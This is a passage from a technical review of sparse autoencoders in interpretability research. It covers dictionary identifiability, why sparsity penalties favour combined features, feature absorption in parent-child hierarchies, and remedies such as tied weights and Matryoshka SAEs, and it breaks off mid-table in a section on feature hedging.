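An SAE must learn the dictionary as well as the code, so a unique code for a known dictionary is not enough. The data can also reveal the feature directions. Suppose there are three features in three dimensions, with exactly two present in each activation. Every activation then lies on one of three planes, one for each pair of features. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 in a line, which gives the direction of feature 1. If features 1 and 2 only occurred together, only one plane would contain them, and many other pairs of directions in that plane could reproduce the same activations.

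Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove a general version. They require that the combinations containing any given feature share no other feature. They also require that the combinations satisfy a regularity condition, that sparse codes under the true dictionary are unique, and that there are enough varied examples. Under these conditions, any dictionary of the same size that explains the data with equally sparse codes is the true one, up to the order and scaling of its columns. When there is a little noise, the error in the directions grows at most in proportion to it.

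The number of examples sufficient for the theorem can be very large. For N features with k present, the theorem's construction uses N(k − 1)·C(N, k) + N examples, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from N. That is 17,936 examples for 16 features with three present, but about 6 × 10¹⁴ for 512 features with five present. Conjecture trained on roughly 15 million activations, so an SAE needs far fewer examples in practice than the theorem's construction uses.

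The theorem also leaves open how to find the dictionary. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) shows that minimising the L1 norm over the dictionary and codes together recovers both, provided the starting point is close enough to the truth. The limit on overlap is essentially the same as for a known dictionary. An SAE starts from random weights and has to compute its codes with a single encoder pass, so neither result proves that training will succeed.

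Finding the right dictionary doesn't guarantee unique codes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well yet activate different latents on the same input. They show that the codes are nearly determined if the directions the SAE uses together are close to perpendicular and the combinations are varied enough. In particular, there must be no two latents that always fire together.

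### Conditions that the successful tests share

The tests in which SAEs recovered the features share many of the conditions in these theorems. Every feature is a fixed direction, and the activations contain little or no noise. Few features are present at once, about five of 512 in Conjecture's data and at most three of 16 in Song and colleagues'. Features that sometimes occur together also occur apart, which makes their separate directions visible. The correlations in Conjecture's data were weak enough that there were many cases of correlated features occurring apart.

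The SAEs also had favourable settings. They had at least as many latents as there were features, and their codes were about as sparse as the true ones, because the experimenters either set k to the right number or tried many penalties and could see which one worked. Sparsity matters because a wrong L0 can mix features even when everything else is right. The SAEs were trained for long enough, which Conjecture's first SAEs on a language model probably were not.

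When some of these conditions don't hold, recovery can fail completely. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on data in which some features occur only alongside others, and none of the runs recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine similarity with a true feature was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times as many latents fired as there were features present.

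An SAE can meet most of the conditions and still fail to recover the true features. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the correct width and average L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all 3,200, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only three. Both had the same data, width and target L0, but they used different rules to choose which latents could fire.

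## Why does a sparsity penalty favour combinations of features?

An SAE can also miss the true features because a different dictionary has a lower loss. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the L1 penalty favours learning common combinations of features instead of the features themselves, and that some rarer features may then get no latent.

### The arithmetic

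Suppose two features have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, and both are present with strength 1. The activation is d₁ + d₂. If each feature has its own latent, both latents fire at 1 and the sum of latent activations is 2. A single latent with decoder direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2 reconstructs the same activation by firing at √2, or about 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the L1 penalty decides, and it favours the combined latent. (Dividing by √2 keeps the decoder direction at length one. Experimenters usually fix this length, because otherwise an SAE could shrink the penalty by firing weakly and lengthening its decoder directions.)

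A combined latent reduces the penalty for the same reason that walking diagonally across a square is shorter than walking along two of its sides. The reduction grows with the number of features. When n features occur together, the penalty is n if they are on separate latents and √n if they are on a combined one. A penalty on the number of latents that fire also favours combinations, since one latent replaces n.

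The combined latent reduces the sparsity penalty only if the two single latents are inactive when it fires. Commenters on Till's post worked out how an encoder could keep them inactive. In the version below, x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two directions in the activation.

| Features present | Latent 1: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Latent 2: ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | Latent 3: √2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
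| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

Latent 1 has a negative encoder weight on feature 2, but its decoder direction is just d₁. The scheme therefore needs an untied SAE.

Now suppose there is a third feature, perpendicular to the others and also of strength 1, but the SAE has only three latents. It can give each feature its own latent, or it can use the third latent for features 1 and 2 together and leave out feature 3. If the penalty weight λ is 0.1 and features 1 and 2 occur together in 20 per cent of inputs, the combined latent lowers the L1 by about 0.586 on those inputs, and so lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 0.586 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0117. Leaving out feature 3 adds a squared error of 1 whenever it occurs but avoids a penalty of 0.1, so the loss on those inputs rises by 0.9. Leaving it out therefore gives a lower average loss if it occurs in less than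 0.0117/0.9, or about 1.3 per cent, of inputs.

This ignores that the L1 penalty shrinks activations, but including the shrinkage only moves the threshold to about 1.2 per cent. The penalty weight λ matters much more. The threshold is about 0.12 per cent at λ = 0.01 and about 5 per cent at λ = 0.3.

A smaller penalty would therefore preserve most rare features, but Till pointed out that it would also weaken the pressure towards a sparse code, which is the penalty's purpose. Till also doubted that extra latents would solve the problem. A fourth latent could represent feature 3, but the combined latent would remain. If features 1 and 2 occur together in varying proportions, the fourth latent might instead represent a second mixture of them in different proportions. Till suspected that this explains feature splitting in language models, where wider SAEs have more specific latents.

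### A test with shapes and colours

Three weeks later, Anders, Neo and colleagues tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), using data that imitate objects of two shapes and two colours. In the basic version, every input contains one shape and one colour, all four pairs are equally common, and each active feature's strength is a random number between 0 and 1. They trained the 2022 toy network to compress these four features into two dimensions. It placed the shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the colours at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. They then trained L1 SAEs with four latents on the compressed activations, at a range of penalties and learning rates.

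In the first case the shape and the colour always had the same strength. At the setting examined most closely, all five SAEs learned mostly mixtures of a shape and a colour, and only one SAE had a latent for a true feature. In the second case the two strengths were independent, and the SAEs learned latents that pointed almost exactly midway between a shape and a colour. A few runs with high learning rates and low penalties found true features, but other runs at the same settings found combinations and had a lower loss.

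A short calculation shows why the latents ended up on the diagonals. Four latents arranged as a cross can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly, whatever the angle of the cross, because every point is a sum of positive amounts of two neighbouring arms. Reconstruction is therefore equally good at every angle, so the L1 penalty determines the angle. For a point with strengths a and b, a cross along the true axes has an L1 of a + b, while a diagonal cross has an L1 of √2 times the larger of a and b. The table gives the averages, assuming that the true directions have length one.

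| Data | True axes | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Always a pair, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs, independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The first two rows are consistent with Till's argument, but they don't explain why the SAEs found cleaner diagonals in the second case, where the advantage is much smaller. In a comment on the experiment, Till noted that exact diagonals would be optimal with equal strengths, but few of the SAEs came close to them. So training was failing to minimise the loss, apart from any problem with the loss itself. Till suspected that SAEs this small easily get stuck in local minima.

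The third row shows a version in which 75 per cent of inputs contained only a shape or only a colour. Some of the SAEs with the lowest loss at their setting now found true features, which none had done before. Many still did not, and there was no clear trend with penalty or learning rate.

### Which features were the true ones?

One commenter objected that the diagonal latents were not a mistake. A plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and the experimenters chose one pair arbitrarily. The SAE is trained on the points and has no information about that choice, so on this view an SAE that learns four directions covering the plane has succeeded. A second commenter went further and argued that the data favour the diagonals.

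Anders accepted the second comment for equal strengths, agreeing that the features in those data were not the ones the team had intended, so the SAE had not really combined anything. But Anders still considered it a failure if an SAE could not recover the known features, because researchers want SAEs to find the underlying features of language models. If the model has a feature for the word "the" and an SAE has separate latents for "the" in three different contexts, it is not obvious how to recover the original feature from them.

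The objection is right about the equal-strength data. Every point in that data lies on a diagonal, so one direction and one strength describe it completely. The four combinations therefore describe the data more simply than the shapes and colours do.

With independent strengths, however, the original axes can be recovered from the data. The points fill a square whose sides are parallel to those axes, and a point's position along the shape axis gives no information about its position along the colour axis. Positions along the diagonals are not independent, because a point at the far end of one diagonal must be at zero on the other. Independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, finds directions that are independent in this way, so it could recover the axes (though not whether each axis holds two opposite features or one that can be negative). The L1 penalty still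 selects the diagonals, and the lower L1 has to be the whole explanation. The second commenter attributed the result partly to the diagonals being the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, but a square has the same variance in every direction.

The penalty goes wrong here because, in the plane, these data are not sparse. The two shapes share an axis, as do the two colours, so every input uses both available axes. Theory suggests that this matters. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) considers K features in K dimensions, with s of them present at a time, normally distributed strengths and the same overlap μ between every two directions. The true dictionary is a sharp local minimum of the L1 cost if

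μ√s < (K − s)/(K − 1).

For two perpendicular directions, μ is zero. The condition holds if one direction is present at a time, because the right-hand side is then 1, and fails if both are always present, because the right-hand side is then zero. Anders and colleagues' strengths are not normally distributed, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but their basic data correspond to the second case. Two-dimensional experiments with randomly sparse strengths in *Dictionary Identification* (2009) gave the opposite result, with the only local minima being the true basis and the same basis in a different order.

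The problem can also arise when sparsity is imposed by limiting how many directions the code may use. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) gives an example with perpendicular features. Every input contains exactly two of them, equally strong and with random signs, but the code may use only one direction per input. The true basis is then not a local optimum. A direction can tilt towards another without worsening the best fit to any input, because each input that contains its feature also contains a second feature that fits equally well. The tilt improves the fit to some inputs that contain both features. The paper concludes that the strengths within an input must differ for the true basis to be optimal. In the shapes-and-colours data, independent strengths do differ, but the true axes were still not optimal under the L1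 penalty.

The runs with single-feature inputs are a better test of both positions. Three quarters of the points now lie exactly on the true axes, so the data contain some trace of the original choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that such data help because most rotations of the basis make the code less sparse when inputs tend to contain one feature at a time. An SAE that learns combinations from these data has made a real mistake, as Anders and colleagues believed.

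But it is not the mistake that Till predicted. As the table shows, the L1 is about 18 per cent lower on the true axes than on the diagonals. With independent strengths, the true axes have the lower L1 once single-feature inputs exceed about 22 per cent of the data. Anders and colleagues attributed the combined latents to the L1 penalty and added that they appear even when 75 per cent of inputs contain a single feature. The penalty can explain the runs with pairs only, but in the mixed runs it favours the true features, so the remaining failures there more likely come from training. An SAE should not get stuck on the diagonals with these data, since rotating all four latents together towards the true axes lowers the L1 at every step. In practice the latents move separately and may get stuck in less regular arrangements.

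"True feature" can also mean a feature that the network uses in its computations, and no analysis of the activations can determine which features those are. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) raises the concern that such analyses find features that explain the statistics of the activations, which may differ from the features the network uses. The toy network's output stage reads out each shape and each colour separately, so the network uses the original features even when strengths are equal, but the SAE's training data do not include that output stage.

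### Penalising similar directions

Till had proposed adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. In the three-latent example, this would penalise the combined latent, whose cosine with each of the single latents is 0.71. But in the shapes-and-colours experiment, the penalty would be the same for the incorrect diagonal latents as for latents on the true axes, because the cosines between latents are the same in both sets.

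Anders and colleagues tried two penalties on the cosines between latents. Penalising the average cosine gave the same diagonals as before. Penalising the average absolute cosine gave either the diagonals or SAEs in which some latents had collapsed onto the same direction. The absolute cosine is the same for identical and opposite directions, so the penalty is no higher for two duplicates than for the opposite pairs in the correct arrangement. A collapsed latent is also hard to move, because the penalty rises along the way. In a typical case, its absolute cosines with the other three latents are 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. On the way to an unused direction, it would pass through a point 45 degrees from each of their axes, where the three absolute cosines add up to about 2.12.

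The idea has worked somewhat better in language models, where a combined latent may exist alongside latents for its parts. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalised each latent's highest cosine similarity with other latents. It reported 15 per cent less composition and 65 per cent less absorption, a related failure in which a general feature's latent does not activate when a more specific feature is present. It measured composition by how well a small second SAE could rebuild the decoder directions from shared parts. Nearly perpendicular directions have few shared parts, so some of the improvement in composition follows directly from the penalty. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) instead penalised latents that a second SAE could rebuild easily. On GPT-2 Large, an automated interpretability score rose slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1.

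### More latents than features

The shapes-and-colours data unusually have as many pairs as features, so four latents can cover every pair. Three shapes and five colours would make 8 features but 15 pairs. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features when the sets are large and each pair is rare, and a commenter pointed out that this had happened in Conjecture's much larger experiment. But with enough spare latents, an SAE could represent the true features and still have room for combinations.

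*Broken Latents* (2024) tested this with four perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each had strength 1 and appeared independently in 20 per cent of inputs. An untied L1 SAE with eight latents learned all four features and left two latents dead. Another latent duplicated a feature, and the last represented two features together. When both features were present, only the combined latent fired, as in the table of encoder weights above.

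These two features occurred together on 4 per cent of inputs by chance, so the combined latent lowered the average L1 by 0.586 × 0.04, or about 0.023, out of a total of 0.8. This reduction was only 3 per cent, but the SAE did not have to give up any feature to get it. By contrast, an SAE with exactly four latents recovered four independent features perfectly in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The rarest features there occurred on 5 per cent of inputs, and no pair occurred together on more than 1.25 per cent. At λ = 0.1, replacing a feature with a combination of the most frequent pair would have lowered the loss only if the feature occurred on less than about 0.08 per cent of inputs.

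The eight-latent SAE did not reach the lowest possible loss either. A combined latent for the other two features would have lowered the loss by the same amount again, and the SAE had three spare latents (the two dead ones and the duplicate).

A tied SAE with eight latents, trained on the same data, learned one latent per feature and left the other four dead. Tying prevents the combination because a latent for feature 1 would need a negative encoder weight on feature 2 to switch off when feature 2 is present, and its decoder would then subtract feature 2 from the reconstruction. For example, if the encoder and decoder directions were both (d₁ − d₂)/√2, feature 1 alone would be reconstructed as (d₁ − d₂)/2. If the latent instead points along d₁, it fires fully whenever feature 1 is present, so adding a combined latent would count feature 1 twice.

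Tying the encoder and decoder would not have prevented the diagonals in the shapes-and-colours experiment, though. Each diagonal latent can use the same direction for both, since it doesn't have to switch off when another fires. The sparsity penalty would therefore still favour the diagonals in a tied SAE when every input is a pair.

If an SAE benefits from learning a combination whenever it has a spare latent, even wider SAEs should learn more combinations. A commenter on Till's post described the extreme case of an SAE with a separate latent for every possible input. This SAE would have perfect reconstruction and sparsity but would reveal nothing about the structure of the data. Till doubted that a single encoder layer could stop latents from also firing on nearby inputs. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, likewise found that optimising only reconstruction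 and sparsity favours extremely wide SAEs. They proposed choosing the SAE that gives the shortest total description of the activations. For images of handwritten digits, this criterion favoured latents for line segments over latents for memorised whole digits or tiny fragments.

Yet in practice, wide SAEs do not seem to learn many latents for combinations of features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, trained untied L1 SAEs on nearly perpendicular features, each present independently on 20 per cent of inputs. Their smallest data set had 10 features, and the SAEs had up to 100 latents. They presented each feature alone and then each pair, and checked whether the pair activated the same latents as its two members did separately. If a pair had its own latent, precision would fall because that latent is not among the expected ones, and recall would fall because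 the expected latents would not activate. Both scores were typically between 0.8 and 1.

Averages this high are possible even if a few latents combine features. The eight-latent SAE in *Broken Latents* has one combined latent and six possible pairs of features, so it would average about 0.83 on both measures if the other five pairs had perfect scores. With 10 features there are 45 pairs, so a single combined latent would lower each average by only about 2 per cent. But if most pairs had their own latents, both averages would be far lower.

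## What happens when one feature occurs only with another?

In the earlier experiments, each combined latent used either a spare latent or one that would otherwise have represented a rarer feature. Combining two features takes no extra latent when one of them occurs only with the other. For example, every text about a dog is also about an animal, but many texts about animals don't mention dogs. In the terms used earlier, "animal" is the parent and "dog" is the child.

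An SAE trained on such data can have a dog latent that writes both "dog" and "animal". The animal latent then isn't needed when a dog is present, so it can stay off. It looks like an animal detector, but it detects only animals other than dogs. This is called absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature's direction. It is a bigger problem for interpretation than ordinary feature splitting, in which a latent for words starting with L might divide into one for capital L and one for small l. Each of those still has a simple description, but an absorbed parent latent has exceptions, which are easy to miss because everything it fires on looks right.

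### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. The parent occurs alone in 20 per cent of inputs and with the child in another 5 per cent. The table gives the activations of the parent's and child's latents.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Correct latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
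| Parent and child | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average L1 | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly. With correct latents the average L1 is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. With absorption it is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.27.

If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the parent's and the child's directions in the activation, the absorbing encoder computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for the parent's latent and √2·x₂ for the child's. When the two features were independent, a third latent was needed for inputs that contain only feature 2. Here the child never occurs without the parent, so two latents are enough and no feature loses its latent. Reconstruction is no worse, so even a tiny sparsity penalty favours absorption. The average number of latents that fire also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25, so a penalty on that number would favour absorption too, as L1 does.

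### The toy experiments of 2024

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a 2024 post by the *A is for Absorption* team, describes the team's first synthetic tests. The data had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, all with strength 1. Feature 0 was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. An untied L1 SAE with four latents recovered all four features when they were independent. The team then changed only feature 1, so that it occurred only when feature 0 did, but still on 5 per cent of inputs overall. The table above uses these frequencies.

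The SAE now learned the absorbing solution almost exactly. When feature 0 occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.99. When both features were present, that latent was off and the latent for feature 1 fired at 1.42, close to √2. Features 2 and 3, which were still independent, each kept a clean latent. The penalty coefficient was only 0.00003, which fits the argument that absorption does not increase reconstruction error, so even a small penalty can favor it.

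In the heat maps, the parent's latent has a perfect decoder direction, but its encoder direction has a negative cell at the child, which the team calls a hole. The child's latent has a clean encoder direction, but its decoder direction is split equally between the two features. At these frequencies, the parent's latent has a decoder cosine of 1 and a precision of 1, but a recall of only 0.8. The child's latent has perfect precision and recall, but a decoder cosine of 0.71 with its feature. Finding both faults therefore requires checking both the decoder directions and when the latents fire.

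*A is for Absorption* suggests that this mismatch between encoder and decoder might help reveal absorption when the true features are unknown, but adds that a mismatch can have other causes.

Four features in 50 dimensions leave no need for superposition, so absorption cannot be a side effect of overlapping directions, and adding dimensions would not prevent it. Absorption also occurs with superposition. The team repeated the test with ten features in nine dimensions, where every pair had a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, and raised the penalty coefficient to 0.03. The hole and the mixed decoder direction both reappeared. The parent latent's encoder direction also pointed away from the eight unrelated features, which reduced their interference with it.

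### When strengths vary

In those experiments the parent always had the same strength, so a child latent that added the two features in a fixed ratio always had the ratio right. In a language model the ratio would presumably vary, so the team let the parent's strength vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the absorption became partial. *A is for Absorption* reports the following activations from a repeat of this run.

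| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The numbers are consistent with the child's latent adding the parent feature at a strength of about 0.78 whenever it fires. The parent's latent would then add the remaining 0.22 when the true strength is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the true strength is 0.75, the child's latent alone adds slightly too much of the parent, so the parent's latent has nothing to add. The activations for a typical pair sum to about 1.49, well below the 2 that correct latents would need.

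Partial absorption is harder to detect than full absorption. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the parent's strength would fall below 0.78 on only about one input in seventy, so its latent would fire on nearly every input where it should. Recall would therefore be almost perfect, because it counts any activation above zero. But the activation would drop by nearly four fifths whenever the child was present, and a researcher who used it to measure the strength of the "animal" feature would greatly underestimate that strength on those inputs.

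### When the child sometimes occurs alone

Real hierarchies also have exceptions. In another version, 5 per cent of the child's occurrences came without the parent. Absorption then causes errors, because a child latent that also adds the parent to the reconstruction does so even when the child occurs alone. The extent of absorption depended on the penalty.

| Features present | Latent | Penalty 0.005 | Penalty 0.02 |
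|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | Parent's | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Both | Parent's | 0.61 | 0 |
| Both | Child's | 1.07 | 1.40 |
| Child only | Child's | 0.93 | 0.70 |

At the lower penalty, both latents still fire when they should. The activations imply that the child's decoder direction is mostly the child (about 0.93) with some of the parent (about 0.36). At the higher penalty, the absorption is complete. The child's latent points midway between the two features, so when the child occurs alone, an activation of 0.70 reconstructs the child at half strength and adds the absent parent at half strength. This gives a squared error of about one half, but only in one in twenty of the child's occurrences. In the other nineteen, the SAE has a lower L1. Raising the penalty gives the lower L1 more weight in the loss and doesn't change the error.

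The team was puzzled that, at the higher penalty, the encoder of the child's latent also had some weight on the parent. The activations may explain this. The latent has to fire at 1.40 when both features are present and at 0.70 when the child is alone, so its encoder needs a weight of about 0.70 on the parent. A negative bias can then keep the latent off when the parent is alone.

### Is the correct solution ever stable?

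*A is for Absorption* includes a proof for perpendicular features of strength 1. It considers a family of SAEs indexed by a number δ between 0 (correct latents) and 1 (full absorption). With d₁ for the parent's direction and d₂ for the child's, the weights are

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | d₁ − δd₂ | d₁ |
| Child's latent | d₂ | d₂ + δd₁ |

When the parent is alone, its latent fires at 1 and the child's is off. When both are present, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's at 1, and the output is

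(1 − δ)d₁ + (d₂ + δd₁) = d₁ + d₂.

Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. If both features are present with probability p₁₁ and the parent is alone with probability p₁₀, the average L1 is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

which falls steadily as δ rises. For the example above it goes from 0.30 to 0.25.

That endpoint differs from the earlier 0.27 because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it includes more of the parent's direction. If the decoder direction must have length one, as is usual, the child's latent must have activation √(1 + δ²), and the average L1 becomes p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀. This average also decreases continuously from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

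The proof shows that the correct solution is not a local minimum, so gradient descent that started from perfect latents would move away from them, towards a wrong solution with lower loss. In the shapes-and-colours experiment, by contrast, some SAEs failed to reach the solution with the lowest loss. The proof considers only this family, so it does not establish that full absorption is the best of all possible solutions.

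Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming anything about how the data arose. The analysis concerns the L1 objective with ideal codes, so it does not depend on the limits of an encoder. It shows that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another is firing. For two latents, the condition uses each latent's activation after subtracting its mean and dividing by that mean, so a latent that is off has the value −1. On inputs where the first latent is off, the range of the second latent's rescaled values must include −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two decoder directions. The same must hold with the latents swapped.

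Correct latents for "animal" and "dog" fail this test. Their directions are perpendicular, so the range would have to include zero, but when the animal latent is off, the dog latent is always off too, with a value of −1. Absorbed latents pass because their cosine is 0.71 and the range includes −0.71. While the animal latent is off, the dog latent can be either off (−1) or firing (19, at the frequencies above). Absorption has turned a general and a specific latent into two that never fire together, one for dogs and one for other animals. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive categories are stable for any set of directions as long as each is absent at least half of the time.

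An SAE can still fail to reach a solution that its loss favours. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* cites a proof that, for two nested features and ideal codes, the best dictionary has one latent along the parent and one along the sum of parent and child. No latent came close to such a mixture of two features in the paper's 200 training runs or in 3,300 further runs with a faster training procedure, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. But the SAEs recovered features just as badly when there were no pairs. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with an average of four to eight present at a time, depending on the number of pairs. Because the SAEs had not separated these features even without pairs, the runs are weak evidence about how nesting affects an SAE that has.

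*A is for Absorption* reports one synthetic experiment on an SAE without an L1 penalty, a BatchTopK run on 12 perpendicular features. The parent was present on 40 per cent of inputs, the child on 60 per cent of those, and each of the other ten features on 15 per cent. With k = 2, the SAE showed clear absorption. These frequencies add up to an average of 2.14 features per input, so correct latents would have exceeded the budget of two, whereas absorption needs only 1.90 active latents on average. With k = 3, correct latents would also have reconstructed everything. The run shows that a tight budget causes absorption, but not whether BatchTopK SAEs absorb features when the budget is large enough.

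### A predicted threshold

The proof implies that, in a strict hierarchy, absorption lowers the loss at any positive penalty. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a definite threshold instead, although for something different that they also call absorption. In their synthetic data, a family such as fruit has a shared direction v, and each child (apple, banana, pear) has the direction v + αrᵢ. The directions rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to one another, and α sets how much the children differ. An input with k children present is the sum of their k directions. The cost is the squared error plus λ for every latent that fires, and Zhang and colleagues compare two dictionaries:

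- One latent per child reconstructs the input perfectly and costs λk.
- A single latent for the shared direction misses what distinguishes the children and costs λ + α²k.

The single latent is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

If α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 with two children present and 0.33 with four. The shared latent replaces more firings when an input contains more children.

In this model, the SAE represents the child features only through the parent's latent and loses the information that distinguished them. *A is for Absorption* describes a different case, in which the parent's latent fails to fire on some inputs where the parent feature is present, but the reconstruction loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two cases and state that their formula does not predict such exceptions, so it cannot tell us where absorption of the dog-and-animal kind begins.

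The formula has a mixed record of predicting the kind of absorption it describes. A numerical check agreed with it to within 15 per cent in all 30 combinations of settings. But the check makes the same comparison that the formula is derived from, so it mostly confirms that a varying number of children can be replaced by its most common value. Training TopK SAEs was a harder test, and the switch came within one step of the predicted k in 12 of 16 settings. The four misses were all in families of 16 children, where the SAEs learned a mixed dictionary that the formula leaves out, with a latent for the shared direction alongside latents for the differences.

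The formula also failed a preregistered test on Pythia-160M. Zhang and colleagues had required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted threshold and how consistently a single latent was the strongest across a family's words, but they found +0.41. They traced much of this to family size, since any one latent is more likely to dominate a small family by chance. They then devised a measure based on decoder directions and, without changing it further, applied it to new families, where the correlations were −0.605 at one layer and −0.914 at another. Testing on new families makes a fluke unlikely, but because they chose this measure after the original one failed, the result supports the formula less strongly than a successful first test would have.

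### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Tying the encoder and decoder weights discourages the hole for the same reason it prevented combined latents. A negative encoder weight on the child would also make the parent's latent subtract the child from the reconstruction. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a tied SAE with four latents recovered all four perpendicular features even though one depended on another. A tied SAE also recovered all ten features in nine dimensions.

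In the second case, however, the reconstruction was no longer perfect. A tied latent must measure its feature along the same direction it writes. If two features with a cosine of 0.1 are both present at strength 1, the latent for one of them measures 1.1 instead of 1. An untied encoder can correct this by tilting away from the other feature. The team compared the error with the error in runs without superposition, so part of it may come from the overlap itself rather than from tying.

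Readers of the post disagreed about how much the result meant. One objected that tying makes SAEs far less sparse on real networks, and that latents from untied SAEs are mostly interpretable and useful. The reply was that sparsity gained through absorption is not worth having, and that a network may have some features that are present much of the time. Another reader thought toy data too simple and too symmetrical for the freedom of untied weights to help. That is a fair objection to treating tied weights as a general solution, because these data contain the problem that tying solves and little that an untied encoder would handle better. The SAE in this setup also has a latent for every feature, and tied SAEs mix features again when there are too few latents.

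### Making a few latents work alone

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, leave the encoder free and change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose several cut-off points m. The first m latents must reconstruct the input without help from the rest, and the loss adds up the errors for all the cut-offs:

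L = Σₘ ‖x − (W₁:ₘ f₁:ₘ + b)‖² + α·L_aux.

Here f₁:ₘ and W₁:ₘ are the activations and decoder directions of the first m latents, b is the decoder bias, and L_aux is the usual auxiliary loss that discourages dead latents. The largest cut-off includes every latent, so using only that cut-off gives an ordinary SAE.

In the dog-and-animal example, suppose the animal latent comes first and the cut-offs are one and two. When a dog is present, the animal latent alone can reconstruct the animal part, leaving a squared error of 1. If absorption stops it from firing on dogs, the squared error is 2. Absorption still reduces the L1 by 0.59 on that input, but it now adds 1 to the squared error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. The penalties in the toy experiments above were at most 0.03.

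Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a tree of on/off features in 20 dimensions, in which each feature could occur only if its parent did. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with as many latents as there were features, and redrew the Matryoshka SAE's cut-offs at random at each training step. In the standard SAE, the latent for a parent feature was off whenever one of that feature's children was present, and the decoder directions of the child latents included the parent's direction. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents fired regardless of which children were present, and the heat map was diagonal apart from some faint cells. Some mixing is to be expected, because the first few latents in effect form an SAE with too few latents for its data.

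The protection depends on the order of the latents. A hole raises the loss only at cut-offs that include the parent's latent and leave out the child's. Normally the parent should come first, because it is more common and accounts for more of the error. But if dogs had a strength of 10 and animals a strength of 1, the dog direction would account for far more error even at a fifth of the frequency. The first latent would then represent dogs, along with the animal feature that always accompanies them. The animal latent would come later, so its hole would not raise the loss at any cut-off.

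A later design, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), assigns latents to parents during training and lets a child latent fire only if its parent is firing, so the parent cannot have a hole where the child fires. It combines this rule with nested reconstruction losses because firing together is poor evidence of a real hierarchy. In a language model, Cao, Nhat and colleagues found a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" that fired only alongside a latent for words such as "today" and "morning". The two concepts were unrelated, but the second latent fired weakly on political words.

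## What happens when there are fewer latents than features?

The SAEs that absorbed features had a latent for every feature. An SAE trained on a language model almost certainly does not, since even very wide ones miss features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that when features are independent, an SAE with fewer latents than features ignores some of them and represents the rest cleanly. But when a feature without a latent is correlated with one that has a latent, that latent usually includes part of the missing feature. They call this hedging.

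### One latent and two features

The simplest tests used an SAE with a single latent. The data had two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1, and feature 1 was present on 25 per cent of inputs. Only the frequency of feature 2 changed from test to test.

| Relation | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
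| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
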